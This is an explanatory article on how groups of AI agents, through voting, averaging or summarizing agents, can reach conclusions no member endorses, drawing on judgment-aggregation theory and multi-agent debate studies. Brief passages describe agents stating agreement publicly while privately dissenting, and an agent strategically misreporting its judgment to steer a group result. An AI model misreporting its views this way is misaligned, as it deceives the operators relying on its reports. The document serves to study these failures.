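# When Group Deliberation Among AI Agents Produces Conclusions No Member Endorses

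## What it means for no member to endorse a group's conclusion

Groups of AI agents often produce one joint answer to a question that each member could also answer alone. An agent here is a language model with a task, instructions and some memory of the exchange. A group may consist of copies of one model or of several different models. The members can discuss the question, vote on it, or pass their drafts to an additional agent that writes the final version. All of these methods can produce a conclusion that no member would have given on its own. Committees, juries and expert panels face the same problem, and most of the theory about it comes from the study of human groups.

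Suppose an operator asks three AI agents to review a software library before a company adopts it. Each agent judges whether the code passes the security checks, whether anybody still maintains it, and whether its license allows commercial use. Each agent finds exactly one fault, and no two find the same one. The operator's program takes a majority vote on each question, so every fault is outvoted two to one and the program reports none.

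| | Passes security checks? | Still maintained? | License allows commercial use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three agents support each line of the report, though not always the same two. None of them would have written the report, because each found something wrong with the library.

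In the theory of judgment aggregation, the agenda is the set of connected questions the group must answer, which in this table are the three column headings. The profile is the list of all members' answers to those questions, here the three agents' rows. An aggregation rule turns every possible profile into one set of group answers. This operator's rule is a majority vote on each question separately. Answers are consistent if they can all be true together, given the agreed links between the questions. The bottom row is consistent because a library can be secure, maintained and properly licensed at the same time.

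A group's answers are harder to keep consistent when the questions are linked. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and who agree that GDP is the product of the other two. Although each expert's figures multiply correctly, the average output per worker (103 thousand euros) times the average number of workers (30 million) is 3,090 billion euros, while the GDP estimates average about 3,016 billion. Majority votes on yes/no questions can be inconsistent in the same way, a result known as the discursive dilemma.

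### How groups of AI agents produce a joint answer

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that many of these systems still follow. Each agent first answers alone. It then receives the other agents' answers in its prompt and gives an updated response, and this step repeats for a few rounds. In one example, two agents count the gems in a chest that has 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent began with 225 and the other with the correct answer, 595. After reading the other's solution, the mistaken agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

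This is multi-agent debate. In oversight debate, by contrast, AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge so that the judge can assess answers it could not check alone.

In the 2023 experiments, three debating agents solved 81.8 percent of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0 percent for a single agent and 69.0 percent for a majority vote without discussion. Later gains have often been smaller. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time whether the agents read one another's reasoning or each only reconsidered its own answer.

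Discussion does not always end in agreement, so the designer needs a way to settle on one answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most systems use a majority vote, a consensus test or a judge, and that nearly all of them cap the number of rounds. In a consensus test, each agent states whether it agrees with the current proposal, and the discussion stops once enough of them do. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus thresholds (more than half, more than 66 percent, everyone) with four voting rules. With a small Llama 3 model and a set of murder mysteries, the voting rules averaged 54.8 percent accuracy and the consensus tests 28.4 percent. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like. Agents tended to vote for every answer, and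 59 percent of those discussions ended without a decision.

On knowledge questions, consensus did slightly better than voting. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that consensus did better with a 30-billion-parameter model and voting did better with an 8-billion-parameter one. A group's conclusion therefore depends on its decision rule as well as its members.

A judge or summarizing agent can write a new answer, whereas a vote only selects among existing ones. In the judge protocol in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), a newly created neutral agent reads everyone's final answers and writes a new one. The system in *MAVEN* (2026) instructs a synthesizer to merge several drafts into a single new "consensus draft". *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*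 (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a representative agent that reads five peers' responses and then answers for the group. Most of the models tested withstood one or two peers told to argue for a wrong answer, but accuracy collapsed once there were three. *MediHive* (2026), a system for medical questions, gives its Reporter less freedom. The Reporter picks the answer that a supermajority of agents supports and compiles an account of the reasoning from their stored outputs. The answer therefore has supporters, but the account may combine reasons that no single agent gave together.

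A majority vote on a single question always returns an answer that at least one voter chose. A conclusion can lack any supporter only if the program combines the results of several votes, the program averages numbers, another agent writes new text, or the agents vote for answers they would not give in private.

### What counts as endorsement

A member endorses a conclusion if it gives that conclusion as its own when asked alone at a stated time. The time matters because answers change during discussion. In the gem problem, one agent endorsed 225 at the start, 560 after one exchange and 595 at the end, so the joint answer of 595 had one endorsement before the debate and two after it. This definition covers only what an agent answers and leaves open whether a language model has beliefs.

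An agent questioned alone may change its answer merely because it is asked again. Hao and colleagues took the questions on which their five agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without showing it any other answer. The answer changed in 37 percent of cases. The wording of the request also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8 percent of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7 percent. A single reply is thus weak evidence of endorsement. A careful tester asks the question several times in the same neutral words and reports how often the member gives the group's conclusion.

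The claim that no member endorses a group's conclusion can describe four different situations. They call for different measurements, and some are more worrying than others.

### A combination that no member holds

In the library example, every group answer has supporters, but no member holds the whole set. Detecting this requires the full profile, meaning each member's answer to every question, so that each member's set of answers can be compared with the group's. Vote totals are not enough, since they do not show who voted for what.

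Such combinations are common because an agent is less likely to match the group on every question as the report covers more of them. Suppose three agents each side with the majority on nine questions out of ten, independently from one question to the next. On an agenda of 20 questions, each agent has about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of agreeing with the group's whole set of answers, so the chance that none of them does is at least 63 percent.

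Usually this is harmless. If the questions are unrelated, each answer can be justified separately, and the reader of a long report seldom needs a single author who agrees with all of it. Some designers mix answers deliberately. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent that reads several independent attempts at a task. If none is fully reliable, the agent is to build a corrected solution from the verified parts of several.

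A combination of answers becomes a problem when the questions are linked or when somebody acts on it as a whole. In the GDP example, the median estimates for output per worker and employment both come from the third expert, and the median GDP estimate comes from the first. Each median is one expert's estimate, but together they break a rule that all three experts accept.

### A conclusion that every member rejects

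An agent that did not propose a conclusion does not necessarily reject it. Three agents might value a used machine at $900, $1,000 and $1,250, and a program might then report the average, $1,050. No agent gave that figure, but all three might accept it as a fair asking price. It may also be a better estimate than their own. If the machine sells for $1,100, the agents were off by $150 on average and the group by $50. The error of an average can never exceed the agents' average error, because errors in opposite directions cancel, and if all the errors are in the same direction the two are equal.

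Dietrich and List retell a case that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75 percent, far smaller than the typical guesser's. A group's answer can be accurate even when hardly any member would have given it.

Members can also all endorse a mistaken conclusion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed discussions among AI agents with successful ones and found that the agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes.

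Yes/no questions offer no such middle ground. Suppose the company's program adopts a library whenever the group's three answers are all yes. The group then recommends adoption, but every agent, asked alone, advises against it. This is a unanimously rejected conclusion, one that the group adopts although every member rejects it. The test is to show each member the exact wording of the finished conclusion separately and ask whether the member accepts or rejects it. Every member must reject it at the same stated time, either before or after the discussion.

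Comparing a group's conclusion with a lone model's is not enough to show that no member endorses it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that groups of agents, after discussion, reached the wrong judgment in 19.2 percent of the cases that a single model had judged correctly with the full information. The members may well have come to share the mistake, in which case they endorsed it.

Unanimous rejection should be rarer than a mixed set of answers because a direct vote would prevent it. The three agents would have rejected the proposal by three to nothing if they had voted on adoption itself. Unanimous rejection therefore requires the group's conclusion to come from something other than the members' own answers to that question, such as votes on the reasons for it or an agent that writes the final text. Unanimous rejection is also more troubling, because no member can defend the recommendation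 and the number of agents involved gives a user no reason to trust it. The recommendation could still be right, since two of the three agents dispute each alleged fault and all three faults could be false alarms.

### A conclusion outside the starting range

Discussion can also lead a group to a conclusion outside its starting range, the span between the lowest and highest opinions that members held beforehand. Averages and medians always fall inside this range, so a conclusion outside it suggests that the group did something other than average its members' opinions. With several answer options, the equivalent of the range is the convex hull, the set of all possible blends of the members' starting positions. An option that no member gave any weight at the start lies outside it.

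Du and colleagues found many cases in which all the agents began with wrong answers and ended with the right one. Such a group's conclusion falls outside the range of its starting answers, but its members may fully endorse it by the end. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among models from different companies improved the group's judgment beyond what aggregation alone achieved, and that the improvement carried over into the members' individual judgments. Group polarization, which psychologists first studied in people, is movement in the direction a group already leaned.

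Detecting this case requires each member's answer before any contact with the others and again afterwards. The record has to include everyone with a say in the outcome. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a simulated group in which hawkish or skeptical advisors pushed the discussion toward tougher safeguards, while the leader's final judgment stayed close to where it began. Someone who recorded only the advisors' opening views could mistake the leader's old opinion for a product of the discussion.

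A control without discussion is also necessary, because agents often change their answers without any influence from others. When Hao and colleagues showed agents only their peers' answers, the agents changed their own answers 2,436 times, and 295 of those changes (about 12 percent) were to an answer that no peer had given at the start. Some of those agents would probably have changed their answers even without seeing their peers' answers.

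### Agreement in words only

In the last case, members agree during the discussion but answer differently when asked alone, so the transcript shows a consensus that their private answers do not support. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small committees of models debate 50 political and social opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies and in 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Yet in every committee, more than nine in ten members ended on the option they started with. The agreement they expressed followed the instructed tone far more than any change of position.

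A more direct test compares public and private answers in the same round. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, called each model twice on the same input. One call produced the statement that the other agents would read. The other asked the same question but told the agent that nobody would see its answer. They then examined rounds in which an agent's earlier private answer differed from the visible majority. An agent that publicly stated the majority's answer in such a round might also have adopted it in private, which would count as endorsement. It agreed in words only if its private answer still differed from the majority's.

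How often this happens depends on the model. In a follow-up with four models, only GPT-4o-mini's public statements differed from its private answers, and only its group improved when the experimenters made every agent state its private view.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had scripted peers all reply "Rome". They then searched the models' internal activity for the unspoken intermediate step, in this case Spain. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in to the peers still carried a measurable trace of their original step, though its strength varied widely. Ni and Zou describe the trace as a represented premise and do not claim that it is a belief. The trace also does not show whether the agent endorses "Rome", which depends on the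 answer it gives when asked alone.

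## How separate votes yield a conclusion that every member rejects

The study of separate votes on connected questions began in law, because a court must often settle several points before it can decide a case. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked whether judges who each hold a consistent and coherent view of the law will also produce consistent and coherent decisions as a panel. They expected a court to decide consistently from case to case if each of its judges does. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they turned to single cases that raise two or more issues. A court can count the judges' votes on the outcome, or it can count their votes on each issue and combine the results. The two methods can produce different outcomes, which Kornhauser and Sager called the doctrinal paradox.

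### The contract case

In their best-known example, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is inconsistent even though every judge is consistent. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the contract and the breach and derive liability from the results, and the defendant loses. This second verdict overrules the majority on liability, but not every judge rejects it, because Judge 3 endorses it.

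Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, explains that the conflict arises because a different majority forms on each question. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority for the contract, and Judges 2 and 3 form the majority for the breach. Only Judge 3 belongs to both, so only a minority of the court accepts both findings. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about the problem, objected to calling the result a paradox, since no single majority holds contradictory views. That is correct, but a court still has to issue one judgment. Kornhauser and Sager thought neither way of counting votes was always better, and *The One and the Many* recommends that judges discuss which method to use and vote on it.

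Grossi and Pigozzi mention in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014) that the French mathematician Poisson made a similar observation in 1837, as did the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Vacca concluded that deriving collective judgments from individual ones was doubtful. The philosopher Philip Pettit later extended the problem beyond courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), he asked what a group should do when everyone agrees that a conclusion holds if and only if certain premises do. The members could debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. Promotion committees, trusts and political parties all face this choice, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma.

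Pettit and the political theorist Christian List also put the link between premises and conclusion to a vote. Dietrich and List give an example about the climate in 2050. One expert believes that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, that the Arctic will be ice-free if they do, and therefore that it will be ice-free. The second also expects gases to pass that level but denies the link, and the third accepts the link but expects gases to stay below that level. Neither of these two expects an ice-free Arctic. Majorities therefore accept the gas forecast and the link, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In this form, the dilemma no longer depends on which question is labeled the conclusion, which let List and Pettit prove a general impossibility theorem.

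### Three premises and three rejections

With three premises instead of two, separate votes on the premises can yield a conclusion that every member rejects. For example, agents A, B and C might judge three premises, p, q and r, and a conclusion c that holds exactly when all three premises hold.

| | p | q | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
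| Agent C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group derives c, although all three agents reject it. The software library example from the previous section has this pattern of votes, with security, maintenance and licensing as the premises and adoption as the conclusion.

Pettit describes three employee-owners who must decide whether to give up a pay raise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these, so each point passes two to one, and the group gives up the raise although every member opposes doing so. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes a negligence case in which the defendant owes damages if there was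 a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges denies a different point, so the panel awards damages that every judge would refuse.

Nehring considers this much more serious than the contract case. If a group cares about reasons, its decision may well differ from a direct vote, and people can accept losing to a good argument. But overruling everyone violates the Pareto principle, the idea that a group should not choose an outcome when all its members prefer another. Nehring finds this principle compelling when members share an interest in the outcome, as the employees do, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision about somebody else, as judges do. An AI review panel looks more like the judges, since the agents have no stake in the library.

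It is unclear how much an operator can infer from a unanimous rejection when, as in the library example, the agents agree only on rejecting the conclusion and two of the three dispute each reason for doing so. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, discuss a related problem called spurious unanimity, in which differences in both values and beliefs cancel out into a superficial agreement. In their example, Ann would gain 30 units of benefit from a reform in one future and lose 70 in another, and for Bob the two futures are reversed. Because each can imagine the reform turning out well, neither is prepared to judge the status quo at least as good, even though the reform would leave them with a combined loss of 40 units in either future.

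In the three-agent profile, whether the group should accept c when every member rejects it depends on how reliable the agents are. Suppose the premises are independent and each is as likely to be true as false before the vote. Suppose also that each agent judges each premise correctly with probability a, and that the agents' errors are independent. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out, so a premise that passes by two to one is true with probability a, and all three premises are true with probability a³. This probability exceeds one half, making the group right to overrule its members, only if a is above about 79 percent. If the agents are right 90 percent of the time, c is true with a probability of about 73 percent, but if they are right 70 percent of the time, the probability falls to 34 percent and the members are right to reject c.

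An agent that saw the other votes and trusted them as much as its own would make the same calculation, so highly reliable agents might stop rejecting c once they saw one another's votes. Nehring's complaint is strongest when the members know one another's opinions and all still reject c, because the group then cannot justify its conclusion by claiming to know more than they do.

### Why it takes three premises

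Counting the "no" votes shows when unanimous rejection is possible. Suppose a group of n members votes on k premises, and c is true only if all the premises are.

1. If every member rejects c, every member rejects at least one premise. The profile therefore contains at least n rejections of premises.
2. If every premise wins a majority, fewer than n/2 members reject each one. The profile therefore contains fewer than kn/2 such rejections.
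3. Both can be true only if n is less than kn/2, which means that k is greater than 2.

In the contract case, each of the two premises passes only if at most one of the three judges rejects it. If both pass, there are at most two "no" votes, so at least one judge must accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. But if the program lets ties pass instead of requiring a strict majority, two premises are enough to yield a conclusion that every member rejects, because two agents can each reject a different premise and both premises will still pass.

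Nehring shows that the group can rule out this problem by requiring each premise to receive more than a 1 − 1/k share of the votes. Fewer than n/k members then reject any given premise, so there are fewer than n rejections in total, and at least one member rejects no premise and therefore accepts c. A lower threshold does not work in general, because in a group of k members who each reject a different premise, every premise receives a share of exactly 1 − 1/k. With three premises, the share must exceed two-thirds, which requires unanimity among three agents. With ten premises, it must exceed 90 percent, so a single agent in a group of ten can block any premise.

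This fix works only if c requires every premise. Many rubrics instead pass work that meets enough of the criteria, say three out of four. Suppose agent A accepts criteria 1 and 2, agent B accepts 2 and 3, agent C accepts 1 and 3, and nobody accepts 4. Each agent accepts only two criteria and would fail the work, but a majority accepts each of criteria 1, 2 and 3, so the group passes it. Requiring unanimity on each criterion creates the opposite error. If each agent accepts a different set of three criteria, all of them would pass the work, but the group fails it because they agree on only one criterion. Nehring proves that if such a rubric has at least four criteria and requires more than one but not all of them, every rule that decides each criterion separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous group, unless one fixed member always decides.

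### The same problem with numbers

The problem can arise even when members give precise numbers instead of yes/no answers, so rounding opinions to one of two values is not its only cause. Dietrich and List show this with an example in which GDP must equal output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
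| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The median estimates of output per worker and number of workers multiply to 2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The product of the average estimates is about 74 billion higher than the average GDP estimate. An average of products equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated across the experts. Here the experts who expect more output per worker expect fewer workers, so the average GDP estimate is lower than the product.

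Averaging numerical estimates separately can similarly produce a conclusion that no member holds. Suppose one forecaster expects output of 100 thousand euros per worker and 20 million workers, and another expects 50 thousand euros and 40 million workers. Both predict a GDP of 2,000 billion euros. A program that averages each input and multiplies the results reports 2,250 billion, which is higher than either forecaster's prediction even though each average lies between their estimates.

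Another commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* proposed using probabilities instead of true and false, and expected this to reduce the inconsistency. It does in the three-agent profile. If each agent gives 90 percent to each of the two premises it accepts and 10 percent to the one it rejects, and treats them as independent, it gives c a probability of about 8 percent. The group's average for each premise is 63 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives c a probability of about 25 percent. The group now rejects c, as its members do, but its estimate is still about three times as high as any of theirs.

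### Ostrogorski's paradox

A related result, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, is that a party can win an election even though a majority of voters disagree with it on every issue. Suppose five voters choose between the Reds and the Blues, who disagree on three issues. Two voters side with the Blues on all three. The other three each side with the Reds on two issues and with the Blues on one, a different one for each voter. If everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, the Reds win three to two. But on each issue, one of the Red voters agrees with the two Blue voters, so the Blue position has a majority.

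Christian List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, points out that the issues in Ostrogorski's paradox are not logically connected. Voters connect them by counting the issues on which they agree with each party. Similarly, if graders each pass an essay when they judge that it meets two of three criteria, most of them could pass it even though majority votes on the separate criteria would fail it.

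With three issues, issue-by-issue voting can produce a result that a majority of voters reject, but never one that all of them reject. If all n voters preferred the Reds, each would side with the Blues on at most one issue, so the Blues would get at most n votes across the three issues. They would need more than n to win two issues.

### How often such profiles arise

List calculated how often majority voting would give an inconsistent result by chance when there are two premises, as in the contract case. The calculation assumes that each voter independently accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, with fixed probabilities. If all four are equally likely and there are three voters, the paradox requires one voter of each of the first three kinds. Six of the 64 possible arrangements meet that condition, or 9.4 percent. The table gives some of List's results for other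 groups.

| Chance of accepting both / first only / second only / neither | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 percent | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 percent | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 percent | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 percent | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | about 100% |

The paradox occurs when a majority accepts each premise but a majority rejects the conclusion that requires both. As the group grows, the chance of this approaches certainty if a voter is more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both. It approaches zero if any of those inequalities is reversed. Competent voters do not necessarily avoid the paradox. Suppose both premises are true and each voter judges each one correctly 65 percent of the time, independently. In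 a large group, each premise then wins a clear majority, but only about 42 percent of voters accept both, so the paradox is almost certain. Greater accuracy makes it unlikely only above about 71 percent, the square root of one half.

List's model gives all voters the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let the probabilities differ and allow any number of premises and any voting threshold. An imagined adversary chooses each agent's tendencies from a permitted set to make the paradox as likely as possible, and then independent noise is added to the answers. Under mild conditions, there are four possibilities as the group grows: the paradox never occurs, its probability shrinks exponentially, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of agents, or it does not shrink at all. Whether the paradox is rare therefore depends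 on the case.

These results concern conclusions that a majority rejects. Unanimous rejection is rarer. With three agents, three premises and every answer a coin flip, six of the 512 possible profiles produce it, or 1.2 percent. The figure changes a great deal with the length of the list. Suppose three agents check k items, and each agent approves each item with a probability of 90 percent, independently of everything else. An item passes by majority with probability 0.972. It passes with the approval of one particular agent with probability 0.891, of two particular agents with probability 0.81, and of all three with probability 0.729. The chance that every item passes although every agent rejects at least one is therefore

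0.972^k − 3(0.891^k) + 3(0.81^k) − 0.729^k.

| Items on the list | Group approves every item | Group approves every item, but each agent rejects at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 56.7% | 31.1% |

With 20 items, more than half of the group's approvals would be for work that every agent would have rejected. Adding agents makes this less likely, because a single agent with no complaints prevents a unanimous rejection. With 21 agents and 20 items, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

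The independence assumption is the weak point of this calculation. Copies of one model probably object to the same items more often than chance would predict, and shared objections make an item fail instead of being outvoted. Agents with different models, instructions or documents come closer to meeting the assumption. Observed frequencies would settle the question, but Liu and Xia note that data are scarce because the classic applications are in rare and confidential proceedings such as court cases. An operator of AI agents can collect the data by asking each agent for its overall verdict along with its answers on the items.

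### When an AI workflow creates them

Many workflows never ask members for their verdict on the conclusion. List observes that both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedures hide the paradox, because each skips the votes that would reveal it. A program that collects only item scores will return a consistent report and an approval, with no sign of a problem in its output.

Checklists are the clearest example. Nehring describes a journal that accepts a paper if it is valid, novel and of significant interest. Three referees can each recommend rejection even though a majority finds each criterion met, so a tally by criterion favors acceptance. An editor would notice the recommendations, but an automated pipeline that stores only three yes/no fields per reviewer would not record them. Nehring also describes a panel that decides whether a new drug is safe, effective and ethical. AI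 agents that screen products or code might be set up the same way.

According to *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, if a conclusion requires every premise, voting on the premises gives a "yes" whenever voting on the conclusion does, and sometimes when it does not. A majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise, so each premise passes. Voting on each item of an approval checklist is therefore more lenient than voting on the approval itself. If one premise is enough for the conclusion, the bias runs toward "no". For example, if three monitoring agents each detect a different danger, and the program raises an alarm only when a majority confirms a specific danger, it raises no alarm even though every agent would have raised one.

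Dividing the work among specialists makes it even easier for a group to reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose agent A alone decides whether code is secure and agent B alone decides whether it is fast enough. A finds it secure but thinks it too slow, and B finds it fast enough but thinks it insecure. The program approves the code because each specialist approved the part it was responsible for, even though both agents would have rejected it. This example needs only two premises, while the counting argument required three because every member voted on each one. Nehring finds that merely giving agents different weights on different premises can frequently produce conflicts of this kind. Whether the group should trust A's judgment on security depends on whether B knows enough about security for its objection to matter.

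Pettit notes that a group may settle questions one at a time, for whatever reasons its members have, and later face a question that its earlier answers already determine. This can happen to a team of agents that records its majority decisions in a shared memory and treats them as fixed. Three agents might decide on Monday that a supplier is reliable, on Tuesday that the price is fair, and on Wednesday that the delivery date is acceptable, with a different agent objecting each time. Together these decisions imply that the team should place the order, but no agent would have placed it, because each rejected one of them.

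## Why no voting rule meets every reasonable condition

When AI agents vote on connected questions, the majority's answers can contradict one another even if every agent is consistent. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a large family of voting rules fails in the same way. The family includes majority voting, rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and a rule that always sides with the minority.

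Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda includes two statements, p and q, the combined statement "p and q", and the denial of each. It places three conditions on the voting rule.

- Universal domain: the rule works for every profile in which each member's answers are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their answers with one another.
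- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on which members accept it, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every statement.

The group's answers must be complete, meaning that for each statement the group accepts either the statement or its denial, and they must be consistent. List and Pettit define consistency narrowly, as never accepting both a statement and its denial, so they also require the group to accept whatever follows from its answers. This third requirement would be unnecessary if consistency meant that all the answers can be true together, because complete answers of that kind already include everything on the agenda that follows from them. No rule meets all of these requirements.

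### A proof with three agents

One profile is enough to prove the theorem for three agents.

| | p | q | p and q | Denial of "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. The statements p, q, and the denial of "p and q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them.

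1. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts p, accepts q, and denies "p and q". These answers contradict one another.
2. If two supporters are not enough, the group accepts none of the three. Completeness then forces it to accept the opposite of each, so it denies p, denies q, and accepts "p and q". These answers also contradict one another.

The proof extends to five agents by adding one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, because p, q, and the denial of "p and q" then have three supporters each. Adding more such pairs extends it to any larger odd number. For even numbers, List and Pettit use a profile in which "p and q" has exactly as many supporters as its denial, so the group must accept both statements or neither.

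### Numerical answers and strategic misreporting

Dietrich and List extend the impossibility to questions with many possible answers, such as estimates and grades. Their first theorem uses six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universality | The rule accepts every profile in which each member is consistent. |
| Collective rationality | The group's answers are consistent. |
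| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members exchange their answers. |
| Pairwise neutrality | Suppose a subgroup favors one set of answers, everyone else favors another, and the subgroup wins. It would also win if the two sides swapped positions. |
| Issuewise independence | The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the group's set of answers, the group's answers stay the same. |

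By Theorem 1, no rule meets all six conditions when the problem is non-simple. A problem is non-simple if it allows three or more answers that conflict together but are compatible once any one of them is removed. In the GDP example, 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros conflict, but any two of them are compatible.

If every member is consistent, two majority answers to yes/no questions cannot contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have given both answers. Three majorities may have no member in common, so three majority answers can be jointly inconsistent even when every member is consistent.

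Theorems 2 and 3 concern strategic misreporting. A member can manipulate a result if the group's answer to some question differs from the member's honest answer and a false report would move the group's answer toward the member's. Averages are easy to manipulate. If two agents honestly estimate 10 and 20, the average is 15, but the second agent can raise it to 20 by reporting 30. Medians can't be manipulated this way. Anyone at Galton's fair who thought the median weight was too low had already guessed above it, so guessing even higher would not have moved it.

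Theorem 2 states that a universal rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Combined with Theorem 1, this gives Theorem 3, which states that no rule for non-simple problems is universal, consistent, anonymous, pairwise neutral and impossible to manipulate.

The contract case shows how a rule without independence can give members a reason to misreport their views. Under the premise-based procedure, the defendant loses, although Judge 1 thinks the defendant is not liable. Judge 1 believes that the contract was valid but can vote that it was not. Then only one judge votes that the contract was valid, and the defendant wins.

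Dietrich and List note that an opportunity to manipulate matters only if members know enough about the others' judgments and care more about the outcome than about truthfulness. AI agents with no stake in the result may have no motive to manipulate, but an agent instructed to secure a particular outcome does, and in multi-agent debate it can see the others' answers.

### Which condition a designer could drop

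Dietrich and List consider the first four conditions hard to give up and the last two more open to dispute. They write mainly about committees and expert panels, and some of the conditions have less force when the members are AI agents.

Dropping monotonicity achieves little, although it seems the easiest condition to give up because averaging violates it and averaging seems sensible. With estimates of 10 and 20, if the first agent switches to the group's 15, the average moves to 17.5. Without monotonicity, averages of connected quantities are still inconsistent, and the three-agent proof still holds because it never used the condition. Some agendas allow a consistent rule that violates monotonicity, though hardly one that anybody would want. Suppose three agents judge whether test A passed, whether test B passed, and whether the two tests had the same result. A rule that accepts a statement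 whenever an odd number of agents accept it is always consistent here and meets the other five conditions, but it would reject a statement with one supporter if a second agent came to support it.

The case for dropping independence is stronger. Dietrich and List ask why a group's GDP estimate should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment, which affect GDP. Without this condition, the group can settle some questions first and derive the rest from those answers, as in the premise-based procedure. In an AI workflow, the designer usually writes the rubric and can set this order in advance.

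The drawback is that the result depends on which questions the group decides first. List and Pettit point out that no statement is naturally a premise, so one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a reviewer may find it easier to judge that a program is unsafe than to judge each of its parts, and may then infer that some part is faulty. Whoever chooses the premises can therefore influence the outcome. Grossi and Pigozzi treat this as a separate kind of manipulation, directed at the agenda instead of the votes. Dropping independence also exposes the group to misreporting like Judge 1's.

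Neutrality may be easier to give up for an AI review panel than for a committee. A wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection, which is a reason to treat "yes" and "no" differently. Suppose the group accepts a statement only if every agent does, and otherwise denies it. In the three-agent profile, the group denies p, q and "p and q", which is consistent. The rule also treats all agents equally and decides each question separately.

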